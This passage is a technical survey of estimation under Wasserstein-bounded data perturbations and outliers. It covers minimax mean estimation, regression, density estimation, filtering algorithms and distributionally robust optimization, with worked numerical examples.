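The theorem concerns n observations, each with d coordinates. The analyst knows only that the variances of the coordinates add up to at most dσ². The risk is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true mean θ. The table gives the smallest risk that any estimator can guarantee, and its last column is for n = 100, d = 1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

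| Perturbation | Smallest guaranteed risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | dσ²/n | 0.01 |
| Constant shift | ρ² + dσ²/n | 0.02 |
| Independent shift | ρ² + dσ²/(n − 1) | 0.0201 |
| Joint shift | (ρ + σ√(d/n))² | 0.04 |

The worst adversary limited to a constant shift adds the same vector, of length ρ and random direction, to every observation. The shift is independent of the sampling error, so their mean squares add.

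Under a joint shift, the adversary sees the whole sample and moves every observation by ρ√n/(σ√d) times the sample mean's error. In the example this factor equals 1, so if the readings average 0.07 too high, the adversary adds another 0.07 to each. This doubles the error and quadruples the risk. The sampling error is typically 0.1, so the typical movement is also 0.1, which uses up the budget.

Under an independent shift, the movement of each reading can depend on that reading but not on the others. The adversary can push all readings the same way, which raises the risk by ρ², or stretch them away from θ, which raises it by about 2ρσ√d/n. Stretching raises the risk more when ρ is very small. For ρ up to σ√d/(n − 1), which is 0.0101 in the example, the worst perturbation only stretches the readings, and the smallest risk is (ρ + σ√d)²/n instead of the value in the table. With ρ = 0.1, the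 worst perturbation stretches the readings by 1% and shifts them by 0.0995.

### Why nothing beats the sample mean

Half of the proof for joint shifts bounds the error of the sample mean. The shifts move the sample mean by the average of the individual movements, and the root-mean-square size of that average is at most ρ. Adding the sample mean's typical error without shifts, σ√(d/n), gives a total of at most ρ + σ√(d/n).

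The other half must show that no other estimator does better. Suppose the data are normal and the adversary doubles the error. The average of the corrupted readings is then normally distributed around θ with standard deviation 0.2 instead of 0.1. The differences between readings are the same as in the clean data, because the adversary moved every reading by the same amount, and in normal data these differences contain no information about the error of the mean. Even an analyst who knows the adversary's rule therefore has only the average to estimate θ from, and cannot do better than report it.

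Chao and Dobriban draw θ from a normal distribution with a large variance and compute the smallest average risk that any estimator can have. This is a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every estimator. As the variance of θ grows, the bound tends to (ρ + σ√(d/n))².

The optimality holds over the whole class of error distributions with the given variance, and the normal is the least favourable of these. An analyst who knows that the errors follow another distribution may have a better estimator. The November 2025 revision of Chao and Dobriban's paper extends the exact result for joint shifts to other Wasserstein distances, with a measure of error matched to each.

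### Least squares with reliable inputs

Ordinary least squares is also exactly minimax for linear regression if only the responses are corrupted. Suppose n responses depend linearly on d inputs, plus uncorrelated noise of variance σ², and the adversary can move the responses by a root-mean-square amount of ρ. The error is the average squared difference between the fitted and true values at the n given inputs. The risk is then the same as in the last row of the table. For n = 100, d = 5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it rises from 0.05 without corruption to about 0.105.

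Least squares replaces the list of n responses with the closest list that a linear model can produce. The part of a perturbation that is orthogonal to every such list does not change the fit, so the worst adversary uses none of its budget on it. It pushes the responses further in the direction in which the noise has already moved the fitted values away from the true ones.

The coefficients are more sensitive to response errors than the fitted values are. Response errors of 0.1 can change the slope by 0.1 when a single input takes the values 1 and −1, but by 1 when it takes the values 0.1 and −0.1. Chao and Dobriban show that least squares is within a factor of four of the best possible squared error for the coefficients, so no estimator can avoid this sensitivity.

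### One moved point can ruin a variance

Under a W1 budget, Pittas and Pensia's attack moves two points in opposite directions and adds ρ²n/2 to the sample variance. With ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, each point moves by 50, and the variance rises from 1 to 6. With n = 100,000, it rises to about 500.

Regression has the same problem if the adversary can move the inputs as well as the responses. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, the true slope is 1, and the noise is negligible. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move a single point by a distance of 100. Moving one point from near the origin to an input of 31 and a response of −95 uses this budget and changes the least-squares slope to about −1. With 100,000 points and the same ρ, moving one point can change the slope to about −15.

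A W2 budget of 0.1 can raise the variance from 1 to at most 1.21, so the ordinary covariance estimate is good enough. Under W1, the analyst needs an estimator that reduces the influence of some distant points.

### Projecting onto well-behaved distributions

Zhu and colleagues gave the first finite-sample guarantees under W1 for linear regression and for estimating the second moment, which equals the variance when the mean is zero. Their estimator searches a set of well-behaved distributions for one that resembles the data, then returns that distribution's second moment or regression coefficients.

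They call the required good behaviour generalized resilience. For a mean under outliers, a distribution is resilient if deleting any small fraction of it barely changes the mean. For other quantities there are two requirements:

- The best parameters for the full distribution must still do well after the deletion.
- Any parameters that do well after the deletion must also do fairly well on the full distribution.

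If two resilient distributions are close in total variation, deleting a small part of each can make them identical. The best parameters for one then do well on what remains, and therefore on the other distribution. The W1 version of resilience replaces deletions with small movements of the data. For second moments, this version holds if some moment higher than the second is bounded.

How to measure resemblance is a separate difficulty. Even without corruption, the W1 distance between a sample and its own distribution typically shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). With d = 100, halving it would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. The estimator therefore compares only the averages of certain simple functions, namely v · x and max(0, v · x − a), for every direction v and threshold a. None of these functions changes by more than the distance a point moves, so a W1 perturbation of size ρ changes each average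 by at most ρ. The averages also settle down at the usual rate √(d/n). And they determine the second moments, since a square can be written as an infinite sum of such threshold functions:

x² = 2 ∫₀^∞ max(0, x − a) da for x ≥ 0.

If the clean data have a bounded k-th moment, the error in the second moment is of order

(√(d/n) + ρ)^(1−1/(k−1)).

For ρ = 0.01 and unlimited data, this is 0.046 for k = 4 and 0.019 for k = 8. The exponent has to be below 1, as an example with two distributions shows. The first has every reading at 0, and the second has 0.215% of its readings at 4.64 and the rest at 0. Their W1 distance is 0.01 and both have a fourth moment of at most 1, but their second moments differ by 0.046. With k = 2 the exponent is 0, so a bound on the variance alone gives no useful guarantee.

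The regression guarantee also requires a bound on the size of the coefficients, because an error in an input changes the predicted response in proportion to that input's coefficient. The larger drawback is that nobody knows a practical way to search the set of resilient distributions.

### Fitting with a Wasserstein GAN

In *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, Liu and Loh propose an estimator that an analyst can run. It assumes that the clean data follow a normal distribution or one from a similar family with elliptical contours. The estimator uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two models trained against each other. One is a normal distribution with adjustable parameters, and the other is a neural network f, often called the critic. Training adjusts the critic to make the average of f over the data differ as much as possible from its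 average under the normal distribution, and adjusts the normal distribution's parameters to make that difference small.

The critic must be a network with bounded weights. Each node in its first layer computes a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, of w · x + b, where the length of w is at most B. In every later layer, the absolute weights going into a node add up to at most 1. With these limits, moving a point changes the output by at most B/4 per unit of distance, because the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, and by at most 1 however far the point moves. In the earlier example, moving two points by 50 in a sample of 1,000 raised the sample variance by 5, but it changes the average of f by at most 0.002.

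Liu and Loh prove that after training, with high probability, the average output of any critic of this kind differs between the fitted and clean distributions by at most a constant times 2^L√(d/n), plus Bρ/2, where L is the number of layers. For normal distributions, a small difference in these averages means a small difference in the parameters. The errors in the mean and covariance are then of order √(d/n) + ρ, which no estimator can improve on. This rate is better than the one for bounded moments because two normal distributions can't differ only in a few distant points.

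If only a few coordinates matter, restricting each first-layer node of the critic to at most k coordinates reduces the sampling error, replacing d/n with k · log(d/k)/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the numerator falls from 10,000 to about 70.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the best parameters and the best critic, and no theorem ensures this for neural networks. The method is also specific to small perturbations of every point. Earlier work on Huber's model showed that a GAN built on total variation matches the rate of Tukey's median, but that a Wasserstein GAN without the restrictions on the critic is not optimal for estimating the centre.

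### When an input barely varies

Under W2, no adversary can increase the variance of the inputs by much, but a small budget may be enough to remove nearly all of it. Suppose the input x and the response y are independent, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the best slope is 0. With ρ = 0.101, the adversary can replace every x by 0.01y and leave y unchanged. The corrupted data then lie on the line y = 100x, and least squares gives a slope of 100. On clean data, this slope has an average squared prediction error of 100, compared with 0.01 for the correct slope.

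Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, work out how much of this damage is avoidable. They measure regret, the amount by which a predictor's average squared error on the target distribution exceeds that of the best linear predictor. The analyst fits the predictor to a source distribution within W2 distance ρ of the target, and both inputs and responses may differ between the two. As ρ shrinks, the smallest regret that anyone can guarantee approaches κρ². For a single response, the condition number κ is

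κ = 1 + |θ|² + σ²/λ,

where θ is the vector of coefficients, σ² is the average squared residual, and λ is the smallest average square of the inputs along any direction. The 1 comes from errors in the responses and the other two terms from errors in the inputs. Large coefficients magnify input errors. If the inputs barely vary along some direction, the adversary can cheaply make them follow the residuals, as in the example. For coefficients of length 1, σ² = 1, λ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1, κ is 6 and the unavoidable regret is about 0.06. With λ = 1, it would be about 0.03.

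Least squares achieves a regret of order κρ² as long as ρ is at most √λ/4. Beyond that limit, its regret can be arbitrarily large even when κ is small. In the example, √λ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.025, but the adversary's budget ρ is 0.1. Since κ is 2, a regret of order 0.02 is achievable, but least squares has a regret of 100.

The remedy is old. Adding ρ² times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the average squared error gives ridge regression, which statisticians have long used to stabilize regressions with nearly redundant inputs. Nietert and Kuhn prove that with this penalty the regret is of order κρ² for every ρ, which is the best possible order. On the corrupted data in the example, the penalized slope is about 0.01 instead of 100. Their proof also explains the choice of penalty. When a predictor moves from one distribution to another, the square root of its regret changes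 by at most

(2√κ + length of the coefficient vector) × W2 distance.

Small coefficients therefore limit what the adversary can gain from the difference between source and target.

With several responses, the coefficients form a matrix, and the penalty uses the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen an input vector. A second method, which picks the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret over all distributions within ρ of the source, achieves error of the same order. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes worst-case loss instead, also does so for one response, but with several its error can be larger by a factor that grows with the number of responses and inputs. The penalized fit is fast enough for routine use, since reducing its numerical error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many steps. However, it requires a value for ρ, and the paper's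 experiments use only synthetic data.

### Readings with sharp edges

The natural estimator depends on the problem. When clean readings are uniform between θ − 1/2 and θ + 1/2, the midrange, which averages the smallest and largest readings, estimates θ more accurately than the sample mean. With n = 10,000, the mean's typical error is 0.0029, about forty times the midrange's.

A constant shift of any size leaves the midrange optimal. With a joint shift, the adversary can use the whole W2 budget on the two extreme readings, moving each by ρ√(n/2). If both move in the same direction, the midrange moves by the same amount. For ρ = 0.0001 this is 0.007, more than twice the typical error of the mean.

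Chao and Dobriban bound the typical error by ρ√n + 0.71/n for the midrange and ρ + 0.29/√n for the mean. The bounds are equal at about ρ = 0.28/n, which for 10,000 readings is 0.000028. An analyst who expects larger perturbations should use the mean. The better of the two estimators has the best possible rate, except in a middle range of ρ, where they conjecture that averaging less extreme readings does better.

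### Smoothing a density more heavily

The kernel estimator is the standard tool for estimating the density at a point x₀. It counts the readings near x₀, giving closer readings more weight, and divides by the sample size and the window width h. On clean data, a narrow window includes too few readings and a wide one blurs the density, so the best h balances these two errors.

A local perturbation adds another error. Moving a reading by a small distance changes its contribution to the estimate by up to about 1/h² times that distance. Chao and Dobriban at first bounded the total effect by ρ/h², as if every reading were inside the window. But only a fraction of about h of the readings is there, so a root-mean-square movement of ρ over the whole sample changes the estimate by at most about ρ/h^(3/2). The blurring error for a density of smoothness β is about h^β. The two are equal when

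h = ρ^(1/(β+3/2)).

The revised result confirms that no estimator can do better. Under W2 in one dimension, the smallest guaranteed error is of order

n^(−β/(2β+1)) + ρ^(β/(β+3/2)),

and a kernel estimator achieves it with the wider of the clean-data window and the window just derived. This closes the gap between Chao and Dobriban's earlier bounds. For β = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the true order is 0.063, as the bump calculation suggested. The new lower bound describes the Wasserstein distance as the least effort needed to let one density flow gradually into another. Any explicit flow then gives an upper limit on the distance, including flows in which many readings near x₀ each move very little. According to *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro suggested key steps for both bounds.

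The perturbation matters only when the sample is large. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the clean-data window is wide enough up to about 4,000 readings. With a million readings, the clean-data rule would give h = 0.01, and the bound on the perturbation's effect would be about 1, which is useless for a density of ordinary height. A window of about 0.063 is the better choice for a sample that large.

The general result covers d dimensions and the distance W_r, which averages the r-th power of the distance moved. The perturbation term is ρ^(β/(β+1+d/r)). With β = 1 and ρ = 0.001, it is 0.1 under W1 and 0.063 under W2 in one dimension. In ten dimensions it is 0.37 even under W2, because few readings lie near any one point and a small budget can move them far.

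The note on the AI-assisted proof contrasts the success of ordinary smoothing with Huber's model, where averages can be very sensitive to outliers. This contrast holds for estimating the mean but hardly for estimating the density at a point, because counting the readings in a suitable window also works well when there are outliers.

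## Estimators for both corruptions at once

A data set can contain both outliers and local perturbations. In the combined model, the adversary first moves the clean points within a budget of ρ and then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary values. Pittas and Pensia trace this model to a 2022 paper by Zhu, Jiao and Tse, who were inspired by work on chained perturbations in computer vision. That paper and a later one by Liu and Loh studied which errors are achievable in principle but gave no efficient algorithms.

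Under both corruptions, the best achievable error for a mean is of the order of the best error under outliers alone, plus ρ for the local perturbations. The multivariate trimmed mean achieves this error but takes exponential time. The sample mean and filtering are fast, but outliers ruin the sample mean, and filtering relies on bounded variance, which a local perturbation can destroy by moving just two points.

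Filtering would delete two such points immediately, so this attack does little harm. The hard part is showing that every attack within the budget does little harm.

### Learning the whole distribution

Nietert and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning a distribution under the combined model. It estimates the entire clean distribution, not just the mean, and is accurate in sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance is the largest W1 distance between the projections of the two distributions onto any k-dimensional subspace. For k = d, it is the ordinary W1 distance. Accuracy for k = 1 also ensures an accurate mean, because the distance between two means is at most the W1 distance between the distributions projected onto the line joining them.

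Either corruption is manageable on its own. With only local perturbations, the corrupted data are already within ρ of the clean data and need no repair. Ordinary filtering is enough to handle outliers alone if the clean covariance is close to the identity.

To handle both corruptions, Nietert and colleagues first split the local perturbation in two. They count the fraction τ of points that moved farthest as additional outliers. The root-mean-square movement of the other points is then at most √2 · ρ/√τ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. A large part of the data must therefore lie within a modest W2 distance of a well-behaved distribution.

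Their estimator searches for such a part by deleting about a 2ε fraction of the data, chosen so that the remainder is as close as possible, in W2, to some distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction. It returns the remainder.

This search is intractable, so they replace the W2 distance with a quantity that is easy to compute, the total excess variance

Σ max(0, λⱼ − 1),

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The squared W2 distance is never larger than this sum, and it is at least half of the corresponding sum with 2 in place of 1. Suppose the data have standard deviation 2 along one direction and 1 along all others. Halving the spread along the first direction takes a root-mean-square movement of 1, so the squared distance is 1, while the total excess variance is 3.

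The resulting algorithm, W2Project, is a form of filtering. Ordinary filtering uses only the direction of largest variance, whereas W2Project finds all the directions in which the variance is too large and scores each point by its squared distance from the mean within the subspace they span. It randomly deletes high-scoring points and repeats until the total excess variance across these directions is small. It uses the total because the adversary's budget limits the full length of each movement, across all directions together. Bounding each direction separately would give an error of √k · ρ instead of ρ.

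For clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction, the error is of order

√(εk) + ρ + sampling error,

with probability at least 2/3, and a single estimate achieves this for every k. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the first two terms are 0.22 + 0.1 for k = 1 and 0.71 + 0.1 for k = 10. No estimator can improve on their order, but the constants are another matter. For these values of ε and ρ, the published algorithm stops as soon as the total excess over a variance of 2,500 is below 2.5 billion, so it would leave almost any data set untouched. Nietert and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work.

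### A suspected barrier

If the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the term for outliers can in principle be much smaller than √ε. For k = 1 it is ε√log(1/ε), which is about a twelfth of √ε when ε = 0.001. The W2 projection achieves this smaller term but is intractable. According to Pittas and Pensia, W2Project does not achieve it even in one dimension.

Nietert and colleagues suspected that this gap might be a computational barrier. Even for a normal distribution with identity covariance, they left open whether an efficient algorithm can estimate the mean to within about ε + ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors. There was good reason to doubt it, because efficient algorithms seem unable to get the error below about √ε when the covariance is unknown, and after a local perturbation the good points no longer have exactly the covariance the analyst expects.

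Pittas and Pensia showed later in 2024 that the barrier does not exist. Any stability-based algorithm for outliers also works under the combined model if the analyst replaces the stability parameter δ with a constant multiple of δ + ρ, and the error is then of order δ + ρ. Some of these algorithms do not need δ as an input, so they require no change.

The result also holds under the directional budget. Applying the earlier guarantee to that stronger adversary would multiply ρ by √d, so for d = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the local term would be 1.0 instead of 0.1.

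| Clean data | Order of the error | ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 | ε = 0.001, ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than normal, covariance known | ε√log(1/ε) + ρ | 0.087 + 0.1 | 0.0026 + 0.001 |
| Bounded fourth moment, covariance known | ε^(3/4) + ρ | 0.11 + 0.1 | 0.0056 + 0.001 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε + ρ | 0.22 + 0.1 | 0.032 + 0.001 |

The table omits constant factors and sampling error. W2Project guarantees only the last row for all three kinds of data. The theorem also requires ε to be below an unspecified small constant, so the figures for ε = 0.05 only illustrate the rates.

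In the first row, a finite sample adds two terms, √(d/n) and √(log(1/τ)/n), where τ is now the allowed probability of failure. With 40,000 points in 100 dimensions, the first term is 0.05, and the second is 0.013 if the allowed failure rate is one in a thousand data sets. In the other two rows, the √(d/n) term has an extra factor of √(log d).

### Why a large stable subset survives

The proof is easiest to follow when the budget ρ limits the average full length of the movements. If ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the 5% of points that moved farthest can be counted as outliers, which then make up at most 2ε, or 10%, of the data. By Markov's inequality, each remaining point moved by at most ρ/ε = 2. Since the average movement is at most 0.1, the average squared movement of the remaining points is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, or ρ²/ε in general.

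Stability requires the remaining points to have nearly the right variance in every direction. Their variance along a direction has three parts:

- The clean points contribute 1, give or take δ²/ε.
- The squared movements contribute at most about ρ²/ε.
- The products of position and movement contribute a term of order δρ/ε. Nearly all clean points lie within order δ/ε of the mean, and the few beyond that add no more than the same order.

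In total, the variance differs from 1 by an amount of order (δ + ρ)²/ε, which is what the definition of stability allows with δ + ρ in place of δ. Pittas and Pensia improve on the earlier analysis, which had max(δ, √ε) where they have δ, by treating the products carefully.

The same calculation shows why local perturbation is less harmful than an unknown covariance. When the covariance is unknown, outliers can hide a shift of order √ε behind unexplained variance. With local perturbation, the squared movements leave only ρ²/ε of variance unexplained, so outliers can hide a shift of only about √(ε · ρ²/ε) = ρ, and no estimator could avoid an error of that size anyway.

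Under the directional budget, setting points aside by how far they moved no longer works. Independent noise in many coordinates moves every point about the same distance, so no small group stands out. The argument still holds along any single direction, because one can set aside the 5% of points that moved farthest along it. But the proof needs one subset that works for all of the infinitely many directions, and that 5% may differ between directions.

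The proof can be viewed as a game between two players. The first assigns weights to the points, with no weight above 1/((1 − ε)n), which in effect lets her discard a fraction ε of the data. The second picks a direction and tries to maximize the weighted average of the squared movements along it. If he picks first, she discards the points that moved farthest in his direction and keeps the average below about ρ²/ε. The proof requires that she do equally well when she goes first. By min–max duality, the order of play makes no difference as long as both players may mix their options.

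Weights are already a mixture of points, but letting the second player mix directions creates a new difficulty. The relevant movement for each point is then s, its root-mean-square movement over the directions in the mixture. The budget limits only average movements along single directions, and a root mean square can be larger than an average.

Pittas and Pensia handle this with Gaussian rounding, a technique that replaces the mixture with a single random vector. For mixtures of single directions the argument is short. Draw a vector g from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose covariance matrix is the average of vvᵀ over the directions v in the mixture. If a point moved by Δ, then g · Δ is normal with standard deviation s, so its absolute value is 0.8s on average. For any particular g, the budget limits the average of |g · Δ| over all points to ρ times the length of g, and that length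 is at most 1 on average. Hence

0.8 × (average of s) ≤ ρ.

The average of s is therefore at most 1.25ρ. The second player gains hardly anything by mixing, and the first can still keep the average squared movement at order ρ²/ε. Turning her weights back into a subset of the data increases the bound by another constant factor.

### Distributions, principal components and transport maps

The same approach improves the guarantee for learning a whole distribution. Pittas and Pensia let the adversary's budget apply within each k-dimensional subspace and obtain an error of order δ√k + ρ, plus sampling error. Their filter uses the k directions with the largest total variance. For data with normal tails, k = 10 and ε = 0.001, the outlier term falls from 0.1 to about 0.008. Unlike W2Project, the algorithm requires k as an input.

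With many directions, sampling error can be the bigger problem. For k above 2, it shrinks only like n^(−1/k), the same rate as for the ordinary W1 distance in k dimensions. The known upper and lower bounds have the same power of n but depend differently on the dimension, and both papers leave the true dependence open.

Principal component analysis looks for a direction in which the data vary as much as possible. Limiting the local perturbations in absolute units makes little sense here, because their effect depends on the scale of the data. Suppose the clean variance is 2σ² along one direction and σ² along the others. A root-mean-square movement of only 0.41σ can shrink the spread along the first direction to match the others, which makes that direction impossible to identify. A movement of 0.1 is therefore enough to hide it if σ = 0.2 but negligible if σ = 10. Pittas and Pensia instead measure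 the movement after rescaling the clean data to variance 1 in every direction.

For normal data, the direction they find then falls short of the largest variance by a fraction of order

ε log(1/ε) + ρ²/ε.

With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the two terms are 0.15 and 0.2. The second term grows as ε shrinks, but fewer outliers don't make the task harder, because ε is only an upper limit on the fraction of outliers and the analyst may enter a larger value than the true one. For example, if ρ = 0.01 and one point in a thousand is an outlier, entering ε = 0.001 gives a second term of 0.1, while entering ε = 0.01 gives a total of about 0.06.

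*Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) uses the combined model to study maps that carry one distribution onto another at the smallest transport cost. The error in estimating these maps depends on √ρ rather than being proportional to ρ, so a perturbation of 0.01 can contribute about 0.1. Estimating such a map is therefore harder than estimating the two distributions it connects.

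### Outliers that are either far away or close by

*Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) also divides corruption into a distant and a local part, but in a narrower sense. Its adversary replaces a fraction ε of the points and leaves the rest untouched. The local part consists of the replacements that lie close to the clean data.

Their estimator selects the εn points whose deletion changes the distribution of the data most, measured by W1. In case A of the running example, deleting the 50 false readings at 20 changes the distribution by 1.0. Deleting the 50 lowest genuine readings would change it by only 0.16, so the estimator selects the false readings.

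It can also delete genuine readings. If the 50 false readings are at 1 instead of 20, deleting them hardly changes the distribution. The largest change now comes from deleting the 50 lowest readings, which are all genuine, and this moves the mean from 0.05 to 0.16. The error is still modest because the false readings are so close to the genuine ones, but leaving the data alone would have been more accurate here.

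The theory rests on an assumption about where the false points lie. Let r be the largest W1 change that deleting a fraction ε of the clean distribution can cause. False points within r of the clean data count as near, provided they can be matched to clean data without crowding too many onto the same place. All others count as far, and the deletion that changes the distribution most must remove all of them. This second condition nearly assumes that the estimator works. The theorem adds that the points left behind cause an error of order r at most, apart from sampling error.

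For clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction, r is of order √(εd). Xu and colleagues prove that no estimator can do better when d is at most of order 1/ε (20 for ε = 0.05), so the optimality result does not extend to high dimensions. In their finite-sample example, where the clean data are spread uniformly over a cube of side 1, the far points must be at a distance of order n√d, or about 1,400 for 1,000 points in two dimensions. However, the method does not require the clean covariance to be close to the identity, as the sharpest guarantees for ordinary filtering do, and the analyst need not know its scale.

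Searching all subsets is infeasible, so Xu and colleagues offer three approximations. SinkMarg deletes each point in turn and discards those whose removal changes the distribution most. It tends to miss clusters of outliers, because removing one member of a cluster changes the distribution little. SinkWF adjusts the weights of all points together, using a smoothed version of W1, and has to store the distance between every pair of points. SlicedWF avoids storing these distances by averaging one-dimensional W1 distances over random projections.

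One of their tests uses 500 points in two dimensions. The clean data form two interlocking crescents, and the outliers form a tight cluster either close to the crescents or far from them. The table gives the probability that a method scores a random outlier as more anomalous than a random clean point, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. COPOD flags points with values in the extreme tails, and Deep Isolation Forest flags points that random splits quickly isolate.

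| Method | Near, 5% | Near, 15% | Far, 5% | Far, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinkWF | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SlicedWF | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SinkMarg | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary filtering | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| COPOD | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Deep Isolation Forest | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.42 |

SinkWF does best when the cluster is large, but COPOD and Deep Isolation Forest both beat it on the small cluster near the data. Ordinary filtering has trouble with both near clusters, which barely raise the variance. The comparison somewhat favors filtering and the new methods, because Xu and colleagues gave them the true fraction of outliers. Xu and colleagues also report competitive results on standard anomaly-detection benchmarks, and substantial benefits from filtering heavily contaminated data before training diffusion models, which generate data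 such as images by gradually removing noise.

The crescents test leaves the clean points unperturbed, so it does not cover the combined model. Nietert and colleagues study that model, as do Pittas and Pensia, but neither group reports experiments. Their theorems do not determine how large the error would be on real data with both corruptions, such as readings from a network where every sensor is slightly miscalibrated and a few are broken.

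## Training against a set of possible distributions

Training a model usually starts from a loss. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on a data point z, for example by the absolute error of its prediction. Ordinary training picks the θ with the smallest average loss on the data, which may be a poor choice if the data differ from the distribution on which the model has to work. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead solves

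min over θ of max over Q in A of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where E_Q is the average when Z follows Q, and the ambiguity set A contains every distribution the analyst considers possible. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later work often uses a ball around the data instead. As its radius shrinks to zero, DRO becomes ordinary training.

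### How a Wasserstein ball becomes a penalty

Let A be the W1 ball of radius ρ around the data. The adversary may then move the data points by ρ on average. To find the worst case, replace this limit with a price λ per unit of distance. Each point z moves to the place ξ where the loss minus the cost of getting there is largest, and the right price gives the exact answer:

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average over z of max over ξ of [ℓ(θ, ξ) − λ‖ξ − z‖] }.

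This dual form replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number.

Call the steepest slope of the loss, as z varies, its Lipschitz constant L. At a price of L or more, no move is worth its cost, so the right-hand side is the average loss plus λρ, which is smallest at λ = L. The worst case is therefore at most the average loss plus ρL. If every lower price lets the adversary gain without limit by moving points far enough, the two are equal:

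worst-case loss = average loss + ρL.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* gives this result for linear models when the adversary can move inputs but not labels. For absolute error, L is the length of the coefficient vector, so DRO adds ρ times that length to the average loss. Statisticians have long used such penalties to reduce overfitting. If distance instead means the largest change in any single input, the penalty becomes ρ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The lasso uses this kind of penalty, which favours models with few nonzero coefficients.

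A bounded slope is not enough to guarantee equality. Suppose a classifier uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is a point's margin, every point has margin 3, and moving a point by 1 lowers its margin by at most 1. Moving a point by 2 or less does not increase its loss. With ρ = 0.1, however, the adversary can move one point in a thousand by 100, which raises the average loss by 0.098, almost the full ρL = 0.1. If the loss is capped at 1, the best attack moves 3.3% of the points by 3 each and raises the average loss by only 0.033. For bounded losses, the penalty is still an upper limit, but it can be far too high.

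If the clean distribution lies in the ball, the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the chosen model's clean loss exceeds the best model's, is at most 2ρL*, where L* is the best model's Lipschitz constant. The chosen model's clean loss is at most its worst-case loss, which is at most the best model's worst-case loss. The best model's worst-case loss is at most its average loss on the data plus ρL*, and that average differs from its clean loss by at most another ρL*.

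This guarantee covers the loss but not the parameters. When the loss is the absolute distance to a centre t, L is 1 for every t, so the penalty is constant and DRO returns the ordinary median. As shown earlier for normal data, a W1 perturbation of 0.01 can move that median by 0.22, but this raises the average absolute error on the clean data by only about 0.02, which matches the bound 2ρL*.

### Perturbing each sample, or all of them together

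With a W∞ ball, each point has its own limit, and DRO becomes adversarial training, which trains on the worst allowed perturbation of every example. With a W2 ball, a single limit covers the perturbations of all points combined. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (Xie, 2026) claims that the two approaches coincide in one problem, estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix from normal data, where perturbing each sample by up to ρ gives the same estimate as an existing W2-robust method.

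The formula behind this theorem, however, uses the same multiplier λ for all samples, so it describes a perturbation budget shared across samples. For one coordinate with variance 1 and ρ = 0.1, a shared budget raises the average square to 1.1² = 1.21, while separate limits raise it to the average of (|x| + 0.1)², or 1.17. The estimates of the inverse variance are then 0.83 and 0.85. The equivalence is exact when the limit applies to the root-mean-square perturbation, and only approximate when each sample has its own limit.

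Training for robustness can also leave a method's answer unchanged. Principal component analysis picks the subspace with the smallest average squared distance to the data. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (Xu, Wood and Yang, 2026) shows that DRO with an ordinary W2 ball picks the same subspace for every radius ρ. The worst-case average squared distance over the ball is (√(average squared distance) + ρ)², which increases with the average squared distance on the original data, so the same subspace minimizes both.

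Their remedy is to penalize movement more in some directions than in others. Suppose two coordinates have variances 1.1 and 1.0, and we can keep only one. Ordinary analysis keeps the first. If the penalty for moving a point along the first coordinate is twice that for the second, the criterion to minimize is √1.0 + ρ for keeping the first and √1.1 + ρ/2 for keeping the second. With ρ = 0.2 these are 1.20 and 1.15, so the robust method keeps the second coordinate, where perturbations are penalized less. Choosing the penalties well matters more than choosing ρ, and it requires some idea of how future data will differ.

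### Why distant outliers break the recipe

Suppose the true relation is y = x, with x standard normal, and a fault adds 100 to 5% of the responses. The corrupted data are at W1 distance 0.05 × 100 = 5 from the clean distribution, so the ball needs a radius of 5 to contain it. Fit a line of slope θ through the origin by absolute error, and let the adversary move both inputs and responses, so that L = √(1 + θ²). For slopes between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss is about

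0.76(1 − θ) + 5 + 5√(1 + θ²).

The first term measures the fit to the good data, and the constant 5 comes from the faulty responses. The minimum is at θ = 0.15 because the penalty outweighs the fit. Minimizing absolute error without the penalty gives the correct slope of 1. A radius of 0.1 also gives a slope of 1, but the clean distribution lies outside that ball, so the guarantee doesn't apply. With a radius of 5 the guarantee applies, but it only limits the excess loss to 14, and always predicting zero has a loss of 0.8.

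### Pessimism and optimism

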